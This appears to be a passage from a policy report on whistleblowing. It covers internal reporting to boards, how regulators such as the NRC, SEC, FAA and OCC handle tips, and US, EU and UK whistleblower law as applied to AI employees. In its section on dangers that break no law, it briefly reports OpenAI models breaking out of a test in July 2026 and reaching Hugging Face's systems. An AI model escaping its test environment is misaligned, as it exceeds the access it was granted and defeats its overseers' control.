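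Directors also need a way to check the reports that nobody sends them. Because the company numbers its reports in sequence, the director can pick ten numbers at random each quarter and read those reports in full, along with the record of what was done about each one. Managers must not choose the sample or know the numbers in advance.

Suppose 35 of the 300 reports reach the director automatically, and the director randomly samples 40 of the other 265 over a year. The chance of finding a particular lost warning is 40 ÷ 265, or about 15%. But if staff or software had mishandled 5% of the 265, about 13 reports, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be about 89%. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal a faulty process than to find a particular lost warning. Directors can improve their chances by also looking at cases that were closed within a day or as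 "out of scope".

### When the complaint concerns the chief executive

In the invented company, the chief compliance officer and the head of internal audit both depend on the chief executive to some degree, even though internal audit reports to the audit committee. A report that accuses the chief executive should therefore go only to the independent director and the substitute. They should choose a law firm that does no other work for the company and set its budget themselves. Rule 10A-3 gives audit committees that power, and a board can extend it to safety matters.

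If the chief executive also chairs the board, another director has to control the agenda and the minutes for this matter. The directors should also secure the records before asking the accused person for an explanation, because even a polite question reveals that someone has complained.

The technician's case is harder to classify because she accuses her foreman and mentions a target without saying who set it. The conflict may not be apparent until someone traces the target to the chief executive. The head of internal audit should then hand the question of the target to the director, while the chief compliance officer keeps handling the interlock. If the whole case moved to the board, the machine might stay dangerous until the next meeting.

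### Would directors be swamped?

Directors of large companies work part-time, and the usual objection to a direct line is that complaints about parking and rude colleagues would bury them. The numbers for the invented company don't support this. Using NAVEX's shares for safety reports, and assuming 12 reports a year about executives or accounting, the director's reading at 20 minutes a report would be:

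| Reports the director reads | Number a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 23 | 7.7 |
| Senior executives or accounting (assumed) | 12 | 4.0 |
| Random sample of the rest | 40 | 13.3 |
| Total | 75 | 25.0 |

The reading would take about two hours a month and, at an assumed $500 an hour, cost $12,500 a year. If every employee ticked the box and all 300 reports arrived, it would take 100 hours a year, which three directors could split at about 40 minutes a week each.

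The objection is much stronger at a company the size of Wells Fargo, where reading every allegation would have been more than a full-time job. But a director could have noticed the problem by reading a small sample. About half of the EthicsLine complaints concerned sales, so 20 chosen at random would have included about ten of them, with a 99% chance of at least five. Some would probably have mentioned the sales goals, which did not appear in the totals for each category.

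A more serious worry is that directors who get involved in individual cases will start managing the company, or that employees will stop talking to supervisors who could fix a problem the same day. Directors can limit both risks by leaving ordinary investigations to staff and stepping in only when an executive has a conflict of interest, a serious danger remains, or similar reports keep arriving.

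A direct line to the board doesn't help much, however it is set up, when the chief executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. A director there can read a warning about him and argue for a change but can't force one, so an employee with such a warning may need to take it to someone outside the company.

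## Reporting directly to a regulator

A regulator can inspect a factory, demand documents and impose fines whether or not the chief executive agrees. But its staff also handle intake and triage, so a report can get lost there too. The reporter must also find the right agency. For the technician, that is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States. If she worked at a nuclear plant and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the interlock, its staff would probably refer it to OSHA and to the company running the plant. The SEC would take an interest only if her employer had misled investors.

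### How the NRC handles a report

The NRC licenses nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material. Suppose a mechanic at a reactor believes that a backup pump is unreliable. Under NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the report takes this route:

1. The mechanic can tell any NRC employee, including an inspector who works at the plant. On the hotline, callers reach an allegation coordinator during business hours and a staffed operations center at other times, according to an older NRC brochure.
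2. The employee writes the report down and should pass it to a coordinator within five days. The coordinator and the employee's supervisor check whether the danger is urgent.
3. A review board of at least three people, led by a senior manager, normally meets within 30 days. It judges how serious the problem is, assigns the work and records its reasons.
4. The NRC normally sends the mechanic an acknowledgment letter within 30 days, restating the concern.
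5. Staff inspect the pump, review documents or ask the company for an explanation. If a technical question is still open after six months, the board meets again, and then about every four months.
6. The mechanic receives the NRC's conclusions. For simpler cases the goal is six months, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* promises an update if the review takes longer.

Thirty days is a long wait for an acknowledgment, but this letter is more useful than an automated receipt because it shows the mechanic whether the NRC has understood the problem. Staff act on urgent dangers without waiting for the board. The procedure also sets no minimum level of seriousness, so nobody can reject a report as too minor.

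The most disputed step is asking the company to explain itself. The NRC tells its staff to do this whenever possible and appropriate, because the company has the equipment, the records and the primary responsibility for safety. In a letter from about 2009, the watchdog group POGO objected that a company investigating its own management has a conflict of interest, and that the whistleblower has probably gone to the NRC because the company ignored them or might punish them. POGO wanted the NRC to do its own investigation, using its power to compel testimony.

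The current rules address part of this objection. Unless the danger is urgent, the regulator's staff generally don't question the company when doing so would expose the reporter, or when the accused are senior managers or the people who would receive the letter. Staff must also independently verify parts of the company's answer. But a plant's managers may still guess who complained about a particular pump. A company that receives such a letter should send it to the same named recipients as its internal reports, not to the managers of the equipment involved.

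NRC staff who take an anonymous call may write down the number on their caller display. They must tell the caller that they have done so, but by then it is too late to use a different phone.

### The NRC's volume and backlog

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024. For 2025, its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists reports from outside the agency by site. The figures for operating reactors add up to 141, down from 167 in 2024.

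According to the site figures in NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*, 81 reports about operating reactors were still open at the end of June 2026. At the 2025 rate of 141 reports a year, that is about seven months' worth (81 ÷ 141 × 12 ≈ 6.9), so if the backlog is stable, a case stays open for about seven months on average. This is longer than the six-month goal, but the goal excludes complex cases and those involving deliberate violations or retaliation.

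Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. Companies in NAVEX's data substantiated 64% of the health and safety allegations that reached a finding. The two measures cover different kinds of complaint, so the gap doesn't show that the NRC is too skeptical. Still, a regulator may not be easier to convince than a company.

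The NRC also uses the number of reports it receives to judge companies' own channels. If many workers at one plant write to the agency, they may be afraid to speak up inside the company. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida had 4 reports in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The NRC looked more closely and substantiated allegations that operations department staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. Saint Lucie had 3 reports in 2025, which may mean conditions improved, though fear of reporting to anyone could produce the same number.

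A company can apply the same idea by asking its regulators each year how many reports they received about it, without asking who sent them. A low number of internal reports looks much less reassuring if the number going to regulators is rising.

### How the SEC handles a tip

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before (Orrick, 2026).

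The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's enforcement division, runs the system that records and tracks tips (SEC's *Non-Material Change to Tips, Complaints, Referrals System* (2024)). According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, at least two SEC attorneys evaluate each tip. Specific, credible and timely tips go to other staff for investigation or analysis, perhaps in a regional office or a specialist unit. The SEC may contact the reporter for more information, but the reporter should not expect updates.

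If two attorneys each spent 20 minutes on every submission, the reading would take about 35,800 hours a year, the work of 22 full-time readers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* cites an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort through the SEC's tips. Reading every tip twice is therefore feasible, but it would take up roughly half to three quarters of their time, which may help explain why whistleblowers hear so little back.

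A few people also account for a large part of the workload. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, of which two people sent about 12,000. The same two sent more than 14,000 of the previous year's 24,980. Tips from everyone else rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third, while the total rose by 8%. Software could reasonably group submissions from these senders, as long as a person still looks at each new one, because even someone who has sent thousands of useless tips may eventually send a good one.

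The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. In fiscal 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people.

The EU's whistleblower directive requires each member state to designate authorities that accept external reports, have trained staff to handle them, and work to fixed deadlines. When many reports arrive at once, authorities may deal with the most serious first and close reports of clearly minor breaches. The directive doesn't forbid using software to sort reports, but an authority that left the whole job to software would struggle to show that trained staff were handling them.

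| | NRC | SEC | EU member states' authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | Any employee, then an allegation coordinator | At least two attorneys, by the law firm's account | Trained staff |
| Acknowledgment | Letter, normally within 30 days | Submission number from the online form | Normally within seven days |
| Later news | Update if the review takes over six months, then the conclusions | None to be expected | Feedback within three months, or six in justified cases |
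| Yearly volume | 261 (2024) | 53,753 (fiscal 2025) | Varies by country |
| Backlog | 81 open reports on operating reactors (June 2026) | No figure in the annual report | Varies by country |

The NRC's procedure would probably require too many staff at the SEC's volume. A three-person board that spent half an hour on each of 53,753 submissions would need about 80,600 person-hours a year, or 50 full-time staff, before any investigation began.

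### The FAA's hotline after the door-plug accident

The FAA runs an aviation safety hotline, where it recorded Ed Pierson's letter about the 737 factory. It received 11 reports from Boeing whistleblowers in all of 2023 and 126 in the first months of 2024, after the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

Eleven reports is very few for a company that then had about 170,000 employees. Boeing's internal Speak Up reports also rose more than sixfold in early 2024, so employees were not simply moving from one channel to the other. The accident probably made them more willing to use both. The hotline figures don't show how many of the 126 reports were correct, or how quickly the FAA dealt with them. In John Barnett's case, the FAA took about two months to confirm that Boeing had lost defective parts.

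### What the OCC did about 700 complaints

The OCC, Wells Fargo's main regulator, had a chance to find the cause of the bank's fake accounts more than six years before the scandal became public. Its internal review, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), describes how examiners missed it.

On January 13, 2010, examiners met the bank's senior managers and asked Carrie Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were cheating on incentive plans. She said there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with properly. She added that the bank limited incentive pay in its branches to 10% to 20% of cash compensation.

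Her first argument had some basis, since a high number of reports can be a sign of trust. It could explain why employees reported the cheating, but not why there was so much of it. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners asked the bank to analyze the risk or looked for the cause themselves.

The examiners kept coming close to the problem:

- In 2010 they checked whether the bank's whistleblower process was adequate, but did not raise concerns about what most of the complaints said. That September they wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the bank's goal of selling eight products to each household.
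- They planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level for 2011, then replaced it with a 20-day look at how the bank's auditors covered pay.
- In 2013 they reviewed how the bank handled EthicsLine allegations without testing any. In January 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* articles, they told the bank that they had found nothing in its incentive program that would encourage aggressive selling.
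- In 2015 they judged the oversight of complaints satisfactory after a meeting with managers of the Community Bank.

The reviewers concluded that the examiners had focused too much on the bank's processes and too little on the information they produced. The bank's own auditors had probably made the same mistake. Limited staff was part of the reason in 2013, when examiners wrote that they could not fully assess one compliance program, but reading 20 complaints would not have taken long.

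People also wrote to the OCC directly. From March 2012 to September 2016, its intake unit sent the bank supervisors 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices. The supervisors' filing system had no documents for eight of them. The reviewers rated the intake unit's work satisfactory, so these cases were lost after intake. Three departments kept separate records, and the only comprehensive list did not show how each case ended. This account is fairly credible because the OCC was criticizing itself.

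In 2016 the OCC set up a separate phone queue for whistleblowers and told its call takers to write down detailed information instead of referring callers to an online form. That should improve intake, but the failure in 2010 was that nobody asked follow-up questions.

### The Parkland warning

The FBI's tip line does similar work to a safety regulator's, but on a much larger scale. On January 5, 2018, a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz, a teenager in Florida, called the line. She described his guns, his talk of killing people and his disturbing online posts, and said she was afraid he would get into a school and start shooting.

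The call taker searched the FBI's records and found an earlier tip. In September 2017 a man in Mississippi had reported a YouTube comment in which a user named "nikolas cruz" wrote that he would become a professional school shooter. Agents had closed that case because they could not identify the user. The call taker consulted a supervisor, and they also closed the January tip, without sending it to the FBI's Miami office. On February 14, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

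Two days later the FBI announced that its staff had not followed procedure. They should have assessed the call as a potential threat to life and passed it to Miami for investigation. David Bowdich, the FBI's acting deputy director, told senators in March 2018 that the bureau could and should have done more. In 2022 the government agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle claims by survivors and victims' families, without admitting fault.

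People, not software, closed this warning. One of them heard it in the caller's own words and discussed it with a supervisor. But they could not have investigated it, and it never reached the agents who could. A rule should prevent intake staff from closing reports of danger to life without the agreement of someone who has the power to act.

The earlier tip should also have made the call more alarming, because two people in different states had independently warned about someone with the same name. When a new report matches a closed case, intake staff should treat the match as a reason to reopen it.

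### Which agencies use software to rank tips

The FBI has the best-documented system of this kind. According to the Justice Department's 2023 inventory of its AI uses, the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System scores tips and puts those with the highest scores at the front of the queue for human review. The software sets the order, but a person is still supposed to read each tip.

The FBI receives well over a million calls and online tips a year, so some ranking is hard to avoid. But the description in the inventory does not include how long the lowest-ranked tips wait. A score could also be a safeguard. If software had rated the Parkland call as a threat to life, it could have blocked the call taker from closing it.

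Under the NRC's written procedure, an employee and a coordinator make the first judgment. According to an undated, unofficial account, two attorneys read each SEC tip, which suggests that people make the first judgment there too, but the account doesn't rule out software sorting the tips first. Anyone choosing between regulators can ask each one whether a person reads every report, and within how many days.

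### Government channels for AI employees

Employees of AI companies have several new government channels. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches in any official EU language. Reporters can return to a secure inbox to read updates and answer questions from AI Office investigators, who may need to ask which model or test a report is about.

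California's SB 53 lets covered employees report catastrophic risks, or breaches of the law, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The attorney general is usually the better choice for an employee warning about a future danger, because most critical safety incidents involve actual harm. From 2027, both state offices must publish yearly summaries without identifying details, which should give outsiders a first indication of how much employees use these routes.

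New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicized her office's whistleblower portal to AI workers in September 2026. Any worker with relevant inside knowledge can use it, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). This includes more people than California's definition of a covered employee. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly, and James will be able to sue companies that don't comply. Until then, her office can use existing laws on data security, fraud and hacking, but it may be unable to act on a dangerous model if the developer hasn't broken any of these laws.

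The New York announcement promises confidentiality, but it doesn't specify who will read a report or how soon. The reader's expertise also matters. The NRC can send a report about a pump to an inspector who already works at the plant, but a lawyer in an attorney general's office may need an outside expert to judge a report about a flawed safety test. An employee can make a report easier to judge by stating in the first two sentences what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how soon.

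### What 30 cases suggest about a future AI office

In March 2026, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker proposed a central whistleblower office for the AI industry, based on a study of past whistleblowers. They randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each and recorded 58 details, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

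Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though often alongside other motives.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* makes ten recommendations:

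- pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and make penalties high enough to deter wrongdoing
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats
- accept anonymous tips, and protect whistleblowers' identities with strong computer security
- give the office enough staff and money to process tips well
- publicize the office, and build trust in it through public endorsements
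- consider an advice service for people who are unsure whether to report

The sample is too small for precise figures. Even in a representative sample, a result of 50% from 30 cases could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The lists are also unrepresentative, because they contain famous cases in which whistleblowers succeeded in reporting. They would never include an employee whose supervisor quickly fixed the problem. The shift from internal to external reports therefore can't show how often internal reporting fails, though Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that found the same shift without relying on famous cases.

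The study is about attracting tips, not processing them. The recommendation to hire enough staff is sensible, but the 30 cases don't show how many people an office needs or which work software could do. The OCC's 14 cases and the Parkland call suggest that a new office should decide early who has the authority to act on a tip and who must agree before anyone closes it.

### Inside first or straight outside

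Official advice differs on whether workers should report internally first. The NRC encourages workers to go to their employer first but accepts reports from those who don't. Under the EU directive, workers can choose, but member states should encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the worker doesn't fear retaliation. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting, though it may pay a larger award to someone who tried it. It may also reduce an award for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

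Speed is the best argument for starting inside. Suppose a working internal channel would remove a danger in 3 days and a regulator would take 30. A reporter who goes inside first waits 7 days, and then goes to the regulator if nothing has happened. If the internal channel works with probability *p*, the expected time until someone removes the danger is:

3*p* + 37(1 − *p*) days

At *p* = 0.8 this is about 10 days, compared with 30 for going straight to the regulator. Reporting internally first is faster on average whenever *p* is above about 0.21, so even a fairly poor internal channel may be worth trying first. The assumption that the regulator always acts after 30 days is generous, given what happened at the OCC.

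The calculation leaves out the risk to the reporter and the chance that someone destroys evidence during those seven days. Both are much greater when the people accused control the internal channel. An employee who believes that executives are falsifying test records should usually go straight to the regulator, because an internal report would warn them. The same applies if colleagues have already reported the problem internally without result. If the danger is immediate, the employee should call the company and the regulator on the same day.

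The technician has a fairly good case for reporting internally first, if her company has a channel that bypasses her foreman. Someone could switch the interlock back on within hours, while OSHA might need much longer to arrange an inspection. She should keep her running number and set a deadline. If the interlock is still off after a week, or if the company restores it but keeps the target that led the crew to switch it off, she can take the report to OSHA.

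Reporting to a regulator won't necessarily protect a whistleblower from retaliation by her employer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened 23 investigations into alleged retaliation in fiscal 2025, up from 11 in fiscal 2021, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). Her legal protection may also depend on whom she tells first, so she should check before she reports to anyone.

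## Legal protection for people who raise safety concerns

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. An employee who warns of a danger is therefore safe only if the warning counts as a protected disclosure under a particular law. Dozens of laws offer such protection, and six questions decide most cases:

1. Who is the reporter? Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors and former staff.
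2. What did they report? Many laws cover only breaches of the law, or only certain breaches.
3. Whom did they tell?
4. What did they believe? Most laws ask for a reasonable belief, not for proof.
5. What did the employer do to them? Demotions, threats and poor reviews can count as well as dismissals.
6. What must each side prove about the reason for it?

The main federal law protecting the technician is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers complaints about workplace hazards, including those made to her employer. But if the company fires her, she has only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and she can't sue under that section herself. Some states give workers more time.

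Other laws apply when a product is unsafe. Suppose the technician's employer is listed on a US stock exchange and makes latches for aircraft doors. An engineer there finds that a batch of latches failed a strength test that FAA rules require, and that managers shipped it anyway. He calls the hotline on March 2 and writes to the FAA on April 1. The company fires him on May 1.

### How five laws treat the engineer

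| Law | Who can claim | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Time limit | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company who can investigate | 180 days | The job back, back pay, other losses and legal costs |
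| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who have reported to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC, before the retaliation | Three years from learning the facts is the safe assumption | The job back, double back pay and legal costs |
| AIR21 (US) | Employees of airlines and aircraft makers and of their contractors and suppliers | Breaches of FAA rules or of federal aviation safety law | The employer or the federal government | 90 days | The job back, back pay, damages and legal costs |
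| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The internal channel or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Each member state sets its own | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | The employer or a designated regulator, and others on stricter conditions | Three months, which a 2025 act provides for extending to six | Compensation without a cap, and interim relief if the worker applies within seven days of dismissal |

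AIR21 fits the engineer best. Failing a required test breaches an FAA standard, and telling his employer is enough to qualify for protection, so the act has protected him since March 2, a month before he wrote to the FAA. He has until July 30 to file a complaint with OSHA.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives him until October 28 to file a complaint, but it protects him only if he reasonably believed that the company was also committing one of the frauds it lists, such as by telling investors that the latches had passed. In Europe, his report would probably fall under the directive's rules on transport or product safety. UK law would protect him even if the latches met every rule, as long as he reasonably believed that they endangered someone and that reporting them was in the public interest.

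Each of these laws protects him even if a second test shows that the latches are sound, as long as someone with his training and information could reasonably have been worried.

There have been disputes before over who can claim whistleblower protection. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the senators who wrote Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that the law also covers contractors' employees.

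### Why the recipient matters: *Digital Realty v. Somers*

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards. He had not reported his suspicions to the SEC. He didn't file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days, and instead sued under Dodd-Frank.

In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Paul Somers, who had reported his concerns only to his managers. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. The SEC had interpreted the law more broadly, but the justices thought the definition was too clear to allow that. An employee who has told both the company and the SEC can still sue, even if the company retaliated only because of the internal report.

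The latch engineer has the same problem, because a report to the FAA does not count as a report to the SEC. If he earned $120,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, Sarbanes-Oxley would offer $180,000 in back pay and Dodd-Frank $360,000. The ruling therefore gives employees with evidence of securities fraud a reason to write to the SEC at once, even where the internal channel would solve the problem faster. They can also report internally on the same day.

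### What an employee must prove: *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray analyzed mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his published views were his own. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research. Soon afterwards, the supervisor recommended removing him from the team, despite having given him a good review. UBS fired him in 2012, during a round of job cuts.

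A jury awarded Murray about $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required proof that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't need to prove such intent. The law, which borrows its test from AIR21, has two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not be the main reason.
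2. The employer then loses unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose the latch company cut ten jobs on May 1, and an email about whom to choose mentions the engineer's "attitude about the test results". That email is probably enough for the first step. The company could still win the case if a staff ranking from February already had him at the bottom, though the same ranking from April would be much less convincing.

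In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired Murray, the appeals court again overturned the verdict in his favor and ordered a new trial. It did so because the trial judge had told jurors that a factor counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him.

The EU directive is more favourable to employees than UK law. Once employees show that they reported a concern and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its decision. In the UK, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the sole or principal reason for it.

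Timing alone rarely shows whether a dismissal was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want US law to presume retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, but to let the employer rebut that presumption. This would help the latch engineer, who lost his job after 60 days.

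### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's position in the United States would be much weaker if no rule had required the strength test, because AIR21 covers breaches of aviation law and FAA standards, not every hazard.

Some American laws protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite the federal law for government employees, the railroad law, which protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions, and an Illinois law that covers "substantial and specific" dangers. New York has a similar law. But most private-sector employees who warn of a lawful danger are protected only if their state or industry has such a law.

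This gap matters a great deal in AI, where many of the risks that worry employees aren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The concern is realistic, because staff had already complained that OpenAI supervised its model tests too loosely. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of these complaints, which said executives dismissed them to keep releases on schedule.

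One possible compromise would protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only when the reports reveal a breach of the company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold object that this would give companies a reason to write weak policies.

### Confidentiality agreements and the right to warn

Employees may also stay quiet because of an agreement they signed. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to the San Francisco Public Press, another former employee, William Saunders, later told senators that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity and that those who signed were barred from revealing that they had.

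In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
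- let employees report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization
- support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed

The letter has no legal force, and existing law meets only some of these requests. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from stopping or hindering a person from contacting the SEC, including through a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't cover a warning to another agency about a dangerous model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an engineer who reveals secret test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law.

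Companies have a legitimate interest in some secrecy. For example, an employee who tried to prove that security was poor by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would make the danger worse. That is a good reason to restrict what people publish, but it does little to justify stopping them from telling a regulator.

A clause can also silence people even if no court would enforce it, because few employees will risk their savings on a lawyer's opinion. Gitau and colleagues therefore want a ban on the clauses themselves, modeled on the SEC's rule.

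### Whom California's SB 53 protects

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) partly closes the gap for AI companies in California. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish covered employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate.

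It isn't clear who these employees are. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the definition might include everyone who works on information security. Read narrowly, it might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose now whether to speak.

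Earlier drafts of the bill protected far more people. A California Legislature analysis described protection for employees and contractors, and the San Francisco Public Press found that board members and officers had also qualified. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, removed everyone except covered employees. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. He had talked with a trade group for AI companies, but the public record doesn't show who asked for this change.

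The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said employees would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the burden, because the law requires only reasonable cause, not proof. The risk must still reach the law's catastrophic threshold in a single incident, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

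Supporters of SB 53 can point out that its late amendments did not touch an older California law that protects all employees who report breaches of law. SB 53 also expanded what employees can report under that law by prohibiting more conduct, such as making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights in the workplace.

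SB 53 uses the same two-step test as *Murray*. Before the trial, a judge can also order a company to stop retaliating if the employee shows reasonable cause. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. Such an order may be worth more than damages years later. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

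### New York and the EU

Under New York's RAISE Act, whistleblowers rely on the state's existing labor law for protection. That law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. They have two years to sue.

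The table compares the two states' main whistleblower laws for AI workers, assuming that each person's belief is reasonable:

| Reporter | Protected for reporting a breach of law? | For warning of a lawful catastrophic risk? | For warning of a lawful danger that could kill ten people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee in California | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other employee in California | Yes | No | No |
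| Contractor in California | Probably not | No | No |
| Employee or contractor in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York has no special law for AI whistleblowers, but it protects more people than California does. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and a political group partly funded by its president lobbied to align New York's RAISE Act with California's SB 53.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and people who help someone report. An employee can report suspected breaches, including ones that are very likely to happen, and agreements can't waive these rights. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. The directive doesn't protect reports about a danger entirely outside the AI Act and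 the other laws it lists, unless national law goes further.

The directive also protects some people who go public, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. They qualify if they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Those who won their cases would get their jobs back and double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with five senators from both parties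 in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it as of early December 2026.

Supporters of the bill argue that insiders see dangers first. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may threaten the public. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

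Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Gitau and colleagues warn that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would make employees prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also object that the bill:

- leaves out many outside researchers who test a developer's models without being its employees or contractors
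- doesn't cover breaches of state laws such as SB 53
- doesn't make clear whether employees can recover lost equity

The equity gap could be costly. Double back pay for one year at a $300,000 salary is $600,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

Employers have grounds to object that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes most software that learns from data, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business, so a supermarket chain with scheduling software might have to defend claims under a law meant for frontier developers.

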